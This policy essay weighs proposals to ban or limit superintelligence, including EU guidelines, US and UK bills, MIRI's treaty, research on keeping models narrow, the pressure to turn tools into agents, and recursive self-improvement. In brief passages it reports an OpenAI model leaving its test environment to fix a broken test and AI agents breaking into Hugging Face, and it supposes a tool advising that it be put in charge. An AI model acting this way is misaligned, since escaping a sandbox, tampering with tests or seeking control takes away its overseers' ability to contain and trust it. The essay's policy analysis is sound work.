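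Narayanan's position is partly defensible, because he had said that AI does best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check a proof. AI may still be much worse at choosing which scientific questions are worth asking, or at running a company, but that possibility no longer supports confidence that superintelligence is decades away.

Evidence about the speed of AI research supports the same conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI had recently been improving at about twice its earlier pace. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI to beat top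 human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. They have revised their dates in both directions and could easily be wrong, but a government can't safely assume they are wrong by decades.

The claim that superintelligence is the wrong thing to regulate does not depend on any of these results, because even a government that expected superintelligence next year would need to know what to forbid. In a September post, Narayanan proposed targeting full recursive self-improvement instead, which Amodei's waiting period is also meant to prevent. He thinks people can stay in control without approving every task if they have enough opportunities to oversee the work as a whole. A fully automated loop would remove those opportunities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, treats recursive self-improvement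 as a category of catastrophic risk.

A fully closed loop doesn't exist yet either, so Kaplan's slogan would count equally against regulating it. But the loop has one practical advantage as a target, because an inspector can ask who reviewed each change to a model while the company is still building it, whereas nobody can tell in advance whether the finished model will outperform everyone. The inspector would still need to check that the reviews were real. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that people who must approve every decision often end up approving everything.

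### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "non-proliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to train models or bans on publishing their weights. They argue that these policies will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source.

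Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, issuing repairs more quickly and using automatic tools to search their own programs. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The tools already found flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them for free too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. To prevent biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments track dangerous materials.

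A large effort of this kind is under way. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that US agencies and eight large companies have called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. But resilience is slow to build, because every bank, hospital and small business has to replace its old software, and the habits and budgets that slow the adoption of AI also slow the adoption of defences.

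Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have a poor record here. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they say that attackers need not wait for slow diffusion, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he had agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely available models follow the leading ones closely, and that governments should spend the time strengthening defences.

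Most of what they recommend would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. But they also favour more competition and the open release of models, and admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course on open release would be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

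Resilience also depends on society being able to recover, so it is a good plan for a wave of computer attacks but a poor one for an AI that takes power permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But researchers might have to build a superintelligence to learn whether it would seize power, whereas astronomers could measure the asteroid without adding to the danger.

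### The advantage of an early ban and its costs

Supporters of a ban can turn Kaplan's slogan around and say that superintelligence is easiest to ban before it exists. Nobody yet owns a superintelligence, depends on one for work or could hide a stolen copy. Miotti adds that a ban is also easier to enforce now, while training still needs huge data centres. Kaplan's own comparison with cars helps this argument, since he observes that society accepts more than a million deaths a year from cars for the sake of convenience. A government that waited until people relied on superintelligence might find it as hard to ban as cars.

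An early ban would do little harm now if it stopped only the final step to superintelligence, but a ban on all research that might lead there would take away products that people already use.

O'Shaughnessy also argues that concern about superintelligence draws attention away from existing AI. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies that covered only models more powerful than any then available, which left existing products largely untouched. He also feared that governments would move decisions into security meetings that exclude civil rights groups. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a similar complaint about September 2026, when safety fears dominated public discussion of AI.

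There is little evidence that concern about superintelligence has stopped politicians from dealing with other harms, even though their time is limited. US state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience mainly on the federal government's difficulty in passing laws and coordinating its agencies, a problem that would remain even without concern about superintelligence.

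Their warning about vague powers is more persuasive. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask anyone who wants extraordinary powers over AI to say where those powers would end. Would the government approve every new model, forbid people to publish weights, or stop researchers from moving abroad? Miotti describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. An official would need a more definite description to decide whether a company could start its next training run.

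## Can the line be written into law?

Four texts from 2025 and 2026 try to define what a law on AI would cover. The European Commission's guidelines explain which models count as general-purpose, a category that European law regulates but does not forbid. A US bill and a UK bill would make it a crime to build superintelligence, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop much of the work that leads to it. None of the four would limit developers strictly to narrow AI, but all are meant to leave narrow systems alone, so each needs a way to identify them.

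### The European Union's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that show significant generality and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A company could easily be unsure whether its own model qualified, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a number in them. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

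- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The number is low by current standards. At 6 FLOP per weight for each token, a model with a billion weights reaches it after about 17 trillion tokens:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

At two bytes per weight, such a model takes up 2 gigabytes and could run on a phone.

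A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does only a narrow set of tasks. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would stay outside the rules, even though it produces text, because it can only transcribe. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather stay outside too. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if its abilities are broad.

This arrangement is workable partly because misclassifying a model has minor consequences. A developer whose model qualifies as general-purpose has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later. If a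 government banned every model that qualifies as general-purpose, it would outlaw chatbots that fit on a phone.

### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, S. 5493 in the Senate, became less strict in one respect before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covered AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level.

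OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI by definition matches human abilities, so if Brockman was right, the sponsors' description already applied to a product on sale.

The text they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

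Two other parts of the bill, a pause and a charter requirement, would affect companies sooner than either definition. The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses for systemic risk. Stan reports that it would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

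The other is a permanent ban on precursors. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits.

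Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

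### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, drafted the UK bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not compare AI with people.

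This definition avoids one of Jerry Kaplan's objections, because a court would not need to measure intelligence. It is also close to what many supporters of a ban fear. But it has little to do with generality, so a program that could disable every police computer in the country might count as a superintelligence even if it could only hack.

Nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army, so the draft relies on three kinds of precursor.

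| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity built for AI | Make major suppliers record who uses it and report its distribution |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Make intentional work on it a crime |

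The Home Secretary could add to each list. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction. The required precautions would include filtering training data, not rewarding these skills during training, and watching for improvements in related abilities that might carry over.

The draft would make it an offence for developers to intentionally work towards a superintelligence or recklessly risk creating one. Working towards one would include work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. An improvement would be material if a qualified evaluator would see a meaningful increase in the skill. If a project had produced such an improvement, the court would presume that it carried a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored that risk or accepted it unreasonably. Good intentions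 would be no defence. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also binds the Crown, so it would apply to the armed forces.

The draft may differ from the bill now before Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced that bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech in favour of a new law. The MP needs only a title and a statement of purpose at that stage and can publish the clauses later. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security", and quotes its purpose as prohibiting the "development, deployment and operation" of such systems. ControlAI's draft opens with almost the same words. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban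 on ‘superintelligent’ AI* credits the bill to ControlAI, so the draft is the best guide to its contents, but Sobel can still change the definitions.

He and ControlAI have already used a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, this requires all three abilities, while the draft bill requires only the power to overcome one of the listed authorities. The bill also contains drafting errors that would need correcting. For example, its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about the minister's duties instead of the one that creates the offence.

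Sobel's bill had not become law by December. The government opposes it, and Pinsent Masons notes that Parliament gives bills from individual MPs so little time that they rarely succeed. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that his bill will at least make ministers face the threat, and he wants AI safety on the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

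### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The US bill's second definition uses very similar words. But inspectors under the MIRI treaty would almost never have to decide whether a system met that definition, because the treaty restricts earlier steps. It caps training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

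It also restricts research into better general methods for creating advanced models, but exempts research on specific applications. For instance, a team could try to make a program read X-rays more accurately, but could not publish a training method that would improve every large model.

The treaty is a proposal from a research institute, and no government has adopted it.

### Six systems under the four texts

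Six familiar kinds of AI show where the definitions agree. Two are the chess engine Stockfish and the 2021 version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took far less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The third is a weather model that learns from decades of observations and produces only forecasts. The fourth is a frontier chat model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has no tools. The fifth is a coding agent that uses a similar model to write and run programs for hours at a time. The sixth is a diagnostic system that, like Microsoft's, combines existing general-purpose models.

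For the EU, the table below shows whether the system involves a general-purpose model. For the others, it shows whether the law would stop a company from making and releasing a new version.

| System | EU: general-purpose? | US bill: forbidden? | ControlAI's draft: forbidden? | MIRI treaty: forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Weather model | No | No | No | No |
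| Protein-structure predictor | No | Uncertain | Probably not | No |
| Frontier chat model | Yes | Yes, at least during the pause | Uncertain | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Diagnostic system | Yes, the models inside it | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |

Every proposed line between narrow AI and superintelligence permits chess engines and weather models. It would be easy to write a ban on superintelligence that exempts them.

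It is unclear whether the US bill would cover AlphaFold, because knowing a protein's shape can help someone design a toxin as well as a medicine. Whether that counts as "uplift" for a biological weapon would depend on how much help the department thought was too much. ControlAI's draft is clearer, because AlphaFold makes a prediction when a scientist asks for one and so does not develop dangerous technology independently.

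A new chat model would exceed MIRI's cap on training and fall under the US pause. In the UK, it would be a problem if it had become much better at talking people into harming themselves, but not if it only wrote better poetry. The coding agent is more likely to be restricted because skill at programming carries over to breaking into computers, and because AI companies already use such agents in their research.

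The diagnostic system causes the most disagreement. Patients would see only a medical product, but the models inside it can do many other jobs. The EU classifies the models and leaves the product to other rules. A company that only connects existing models does not take on a general-purpose developer's responsibility for them. Under the guidelines, it normally would only if it retrained one using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Under the US bill, a hospital supplier might break the law by holding a copy of a model with a forbidden trait, even if it used the model only for medicine. ControlAI's draft and the MIRI treaty would probably permit the product as long as nobody trained a stronger model for it.

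Many useful products of 2026 are general-purpose models given a narrow job, so a policy of building only narrow AI has to settle whether to allow them. If the legal test applies to the finished product, developers can make almost any general model legal by packaging it suitably. Applying the test to the components would rule out most of these products, and developers would have to build replacements from scratch.

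### Capability, computing, purpose and warning signs

A capability test measures what people fear, but developers can run it only after they have trained the model. A company might therefore learn that it had built a superintelligence only after it had broken the law.

The result would also depend on how officials counted. Suppose they test a model in ten domains, and it beats people in mathematics, programming and two others. It wins in four out of ten, which is not "most". Now suppose they divide mathematics and programming into five branches each, and the model beats people in every branch. There are 18 domains, and it wins in

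5 + 5 + 2 = 12 of them, or 67%.

An unchanged model could become a superintelligence in law if officials changed the list of tests used to classify it. Officials would also have to choose whether "human performance" meant that of an average adult or the best specialist. Fixing the list and the comparison in advance would make the rule predictable, but developers would then know exactly which test scores to stay below.

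Training compute has the advantage of being known before the run begins, since the company has to reserve the chips, but it is a poor measure of what the model will be able to do. ESM3, a 2024 model that predicts and designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times the Commission's threshold and slightly above MIRI's cap, yet the model cannot hold a conversation. The Commission avoids this problem with its condition about language and images, while MIRI's treaty would need to make an exception for models like ESM3.

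A threshold based on training compute can also miss general-purpose models. The US pause, for example, would not cover one that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers can also train a smaller model on millions of worked answers written by a large one, which gives it abilities that would otherwise require much more computing. The Commission counts the computing used to generate such data, but that amount is hard to determine when the answers came from another company's model.

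An exemption for particular purposes protects medicine and science, but it is easy to abuse. A company could describe a general training method as a tool for drug discovery and test it on drug data first. Researchers can also cross the line without meaning to. In 2017 a team at Google designed a new kind of neural network, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation from English to German and French. An official would probably have approved the project under such an exemption. Almost every leading language model since then has used a transformer.

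ControlAI's draft closes this gap by ruling out the defence that the work was part of research for another purpose. But honest medical researchers would also lose that defence, and would have to show that they had not been reckless.

Lists of precursors give the earliest warning of dangerous abilities, but they include many abilities that people want. A bank needs a program that breaks into computers without help so that it can find its own weak points, and Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for resilience depends on such tools. Under ControlAI's draft, a company that materially improved one could be breaking the law.

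The draft might cover some narrow systems that have nothing to do with superintelligence. One of its four precursor skills is "financial resource acquisition," and an automated trading program acquires money without anyone approving each trade, while its owners constantly work to improve it. A court could reasonably decide that better bond trading does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence, because the draft requires a precursor skill to be a sign of progress toward it. But the same clause requires the minister to list the skill, and a trading firm's lawyers would not want to rely on a favorable ruling when the penalty is life imprisonment.

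A law can combine these tests so that each makes up for another's weakness. Regulators can use compute to identify, before work starts, the few projects that deserve attention, and then use capability tests to determine what the developers may do. The Commission already works roughly this way. Some cases will remain doubtful, as they do in tax law and medicine, and regulators can handle them with licences and advance rulings. An offence punishable by prison needs a clearer definition than a duty to file documents, but the two bills attach their heaviest penalties to some of their vaguest terms.

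### Reason's criticism of the US bill

Writing in Reason, Schlangen objects mainly that the US bill would ban today's AI in the name of a future danger. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that current models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both traits are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account the leading companies are already making systems the bill would ban. Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do instead of for harm it had done, and that its criminal penalties extend to people who were reckless.

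The objection about recklessness is weak. Many countries imprison people for reckless driving, and a developer who knowingly ignores a serious risk is a reasonable target for the criminal law. Governments also forbid some acts because of the harm they could cause. For example, keeping a tonne of explosives in a garage is illegal even if they never go off.

Supporters can accept the main complaint and argue that a list that missed the leading models would be a failure. Sanders and Casar openly want to stop the most advanced AI, and the bill contains a pause to do that. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, so it is hard to maintain that hacking by AI is only a future danger. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

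That is a good defence of the pause, but it doesn't justify the permanent ban on precursors. The pause is supposed to end with a system of charters for advanced AI, and it is hard to see which advanced models could qualify. Any model that writes fluent prose can write a convincing lie, for example, so nearly all of them might count as able to deceive people. The department could interpret the word narrowly, but the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence gives it little guidance. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the companies would challenge this one on those grounds.

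Arms control offers a better model. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thiodiglycol, which is used to make ink but could also be used to make mustard gas. The treaty allows companies to produce it, but those that make more than a set amount have to declare it and accept inspections. The strictest rules apply to chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Sanders and Casar could likewise set a level for each trait and allow chartered companies to work below it, while keeping a ban for the worst cases. The bill would then catch fewer existing products but would depend more on the department's tests.

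Some people who share the sponsors' fears want something less sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach".

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. Schlangen notes that this bill uses the term once and never defines it. Casar could borrow a definition from ControlAI's draft, which forbids AI from doing a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy when it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has set or approved them before each material stage. A programmer could still use AI to write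 code for an experiment a person had designed. Congress would have to decide what counts as a stage when one model runs thousands of experiments overnight.

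## Do narrow systems stay narrow?

A rule allowing only narrow AI would work only if developers could build good narrow systems without first building general ones. The rule would also have to hold after the systems were finished, when programmers could extend or connect them.

### Learning a narrow skill from broad training

The best AI system for a subject is now usually a general one. A leading model for programming can also discuss Roman history and cooking, which few programmers need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked in *On the creation of narrow AI* whether a network sometimes has to learn many skills to learn one. Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, so the team had little reason to want narrow AI to look difficult to build.

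In one invented task, some skills depend on others. A network receives a row of 64 random bits, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Four extra bits act as switches. Each switch stands for its own set of four positions, so the network has to check four positions when one switch is on and 16 when all four are on. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

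The 16-position problem is very hard to learn directly, because partial knowledge earns nothing. A network that has found 15 of the positions but not the last one does no better than a coin toss. There are also far more possibilities:

Ways to choose 4 positions from 64: about 635,000

Ways to choose 16 positions from 64: about 490 trillion

The team trained 40 networks on the 16-position problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four easy problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-position problem, usually within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of that problem.

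The likely explanation is that these networks learned the easy problems first and then combined the four answers, which is much simpler than checking 16 positions at once. Networks with a second hidden layer, where the combining could happen, learned the hard problem much faster than networks with only one, and somewhat more often (27 out of 40 against 19). But even the single-layer networks did better when trained on the mixture than on the hard problem alone, so combining answers can't be the whole explanation.

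"Broad" training here meant training on four closely related skills, which is much narrower than training on most of the internet. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a huge collection of text. AlphaFold and the best weather models also learned from data about their own subjects. A system that has to understand a customer's request or a patient's description of pain is probably harder to keep narrow, because it needs language, and people use language to write about everything.

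### Cutting a general model down

Developers could instead build a general model and remove the skills they don't need. That would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small calculating units in a network. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of odd-or-even problems, then tried to keep only the ability to solve one family. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this affected the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that affected it least. This method is called pruning.

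The two skills often shared neurons, and the amount of overlap depended on the network's random starting weights. Even after the team had pruned as much as it could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. Training the network further on the wanted problems before pruning, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, let the team prune more heavily. It then could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

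The team also compared pruning with training a small specialised network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. In a test of recognising handwritten even digits, pruning could consistently reduce a network from 2,400 hidden neurons to fewer than 25 and still reach 97% accuracy. Neither of the other methods could consistently reach that accuracy with so few neurons. The team then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. They cut between 30% and 80% of the neurons in one type of layer and recovered the lost performance with more training. For a given size and amount of data, pruned models did much better than models trained from scratch or by distillation.

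Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the least important ones, provided the team retrained the model afterwards. This suggests that the language model has no separate set of neurons for Python. The pruned models were smaller and good at Python, but the team didn't check whether they had lost their other abilities, which a regulator would want to know.

Pruning and distillation both start with a larger model. A government that banned all general-purpose models would therefore rule out the most efficient method in these tests, unless it let developers prune or distill existing ones.

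Michaud and colleagues leave open how far specialisation could go. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they need for a job. If its strength comes from a single method of reasoning applied to everything, a narrow system might never be as good.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A more modest aim is to leave a model general but remove its most dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to do this after training, which researchers call unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that anyone with the weights can consistently undo existing unlearning techniques with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Unlearning tends to hide an ability without removing it.

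O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop models from learning the knowledge in the first place. They compiled a list of terms from papers on dangerous biology and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. In the strictest version, they deleted every such document, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

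The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about biology that might help someone make a weapon, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by unlearning could withstand.

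This is the best result so far for removing an ability, but the attack was cheap. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight for each token, it took

6 × (6.9 billion) × (300 million) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which a single modern AI chip could do in about nine hours. A criminal group or a government could spend far more. The models were also small by the standards of 2025, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

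An attacker may not need to retrain the model. A filtered model could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it as part of a question, for instance from a search engine. An unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this. None of the tested defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

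Filtering also works best on subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. Papers about dangerous viruses contain unusual words, while planning, persuasion and programming appear in all kinds of writing. Developers could probably keep knowledge of virology out of a general model, but it is much less clear that they could keep out the ability to plan.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if developers could build narrow or passive systems, they might not want to leave them that way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act for themselves will be more useful and more intelligent than systems that only advise people.

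The economic half of the argument is that supervising a program takes up people's time. Suppose a program can finish a task in ten minutes by taking 300 actions of two seconds each. If an employee spends a minute approving each action, the task takes five hours longer. Competition would then favour companies that removed the employee, as Aguirre also warns.

The other half is about learning. A system that can choose what to look at learns faster than one that has to accept whatever data it gets. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction starts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. An agent can test the middle of the range, discard half of it, and test the middle of what remains. It needs about ten tests, because

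2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000.

A system that learned from tests at random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests on average to do as well. Gwern extends this reasoning to the system's own work. Deciding what to calculate next, which data to collect and when to stop are all actions, and a system that learns to make these decisions well will be better even at answering questions.

One reply is that language models got most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without making any choices. On this view, agents and tools will specialise in different jobs, and both will rely on a large passive predictor for most of their reasoning. This is a reasonable account of how developers built chat models, but it offers little reassurance to people who want to keep AI passive, because it means developers can do the expensive training first and add autonomy later.

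A stronger reply is that autonomy comes in degrees. The owners of trading programs, for instance, strictly limit what the programs may trade, and letting a system choose its own training examples is much less dangerous than letting it send emails. Gwern's argument shows that competition will push developers towards more autonomy, but not that they will always want systems with no limits. The push may be weak for narrow systems, since a scientist who wants to know the shape of a protein gains little from an AlphaFold that can also order chemicals.

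For general-purpose models, companies have behaved much as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a model may become more like an agent even if nobody asks for one, because training rewards it for finishing hard tasks. The page cites o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also acknowledges the simpler reason that customers want agents and companies deliberately train them.

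A tool could also recommend that it be put in charge. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be far more capable than the user's employees, so the highest-scoring plan might be to let it run the project. The tool needs no hidden aim to recommend this. The user could refuse, but the advice might well be correct.

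### How programmers assemble an agent

Turning a language model into an agent takes a short program that works like this:

1. It sends the model a goal, a list of available commands, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that names the next command.
3. The program carries out the command, for example by opening a web page or running some code.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to the first step, until the model's text says that the task is finished.

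The model still only produces text, as it does in a chat, and anyone who can run it can write the program.

What used to stop such agents from working was mostly error. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of n steps when

pⁿ = 0.5.

For a model that is right 99% of the time, n is about 69, and for one that is right 99.9% of the time, it is about 690. An improvement that a chatbot's users might barely notice can therefore let the model act alone for ten times as long. A passive system that was safe because it made a poor agent might become unsafe when its developers made it more accurate.

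Narrow systems can be combined in much the same way. A drug company could link a program that invents molecules, one that predicts how they bind to a protein, one that predicts whether they are toxic, and a laboratory robot that tests the best candidates. An ordinary program could coordinate them by passing each result to the next stage and using the test results to improve the program that invents molecules. The combination would be much more autonomous than its parts, but it would still only look for drugs. If the company replaced the coordinating program with a language model that could choose from thousands of services to meet any request, the combined system would be general, mostly because of the language model. A regulator who wanted to keep a collection of Drexler-style services narrow would do well to look first at whatever coordinates them.

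People who favour passive AI can fairly object that this danger isn't unique to their designs. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, another forum post, points out that anyone who knew how to build a well-behaved agent could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one. A safe predictor such as Scientist AI might still be a better starting point than a model with aims of its own. But the law would have to cover both the model and what people build around it.

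### AI research as a narrow subject

Suppose a system can only find better ways to train neural networks. Its subject is as narrow as AlphaFold's, but its owners could use its findings to train a much more general model, and that model could help design a better research system. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, and it does not require the research system to become any broader.

Automated AI research isn't always dangerous. For about a decade, developers have used programs that search for better network designs and do nothing else. These programs saved some work, but people still had to decide what to search for and turn the results into better products. The danger depends on how much of the research AI can do and whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

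A simple calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose developers need 12 months to produce the next generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation is also harder to produce than the one before, the time it takes is half the previous time multiplied by the increase in difficulty.

| Increase in difficulty per generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
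|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40 months |

In the top row, infinitely many generations would fit into two years, so some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would have to stop the process. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though each generation of AI does twice as much for research as the one before. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer could change as researchers use up the easier ideas.

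### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's AI is improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

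METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

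These figures make it fairly clear that progress has sped up, but the size of the change is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index covers well-specified tasks, its tests are getting too easy for the newest models, and it is unclear how its results relate to messier work outside a test.

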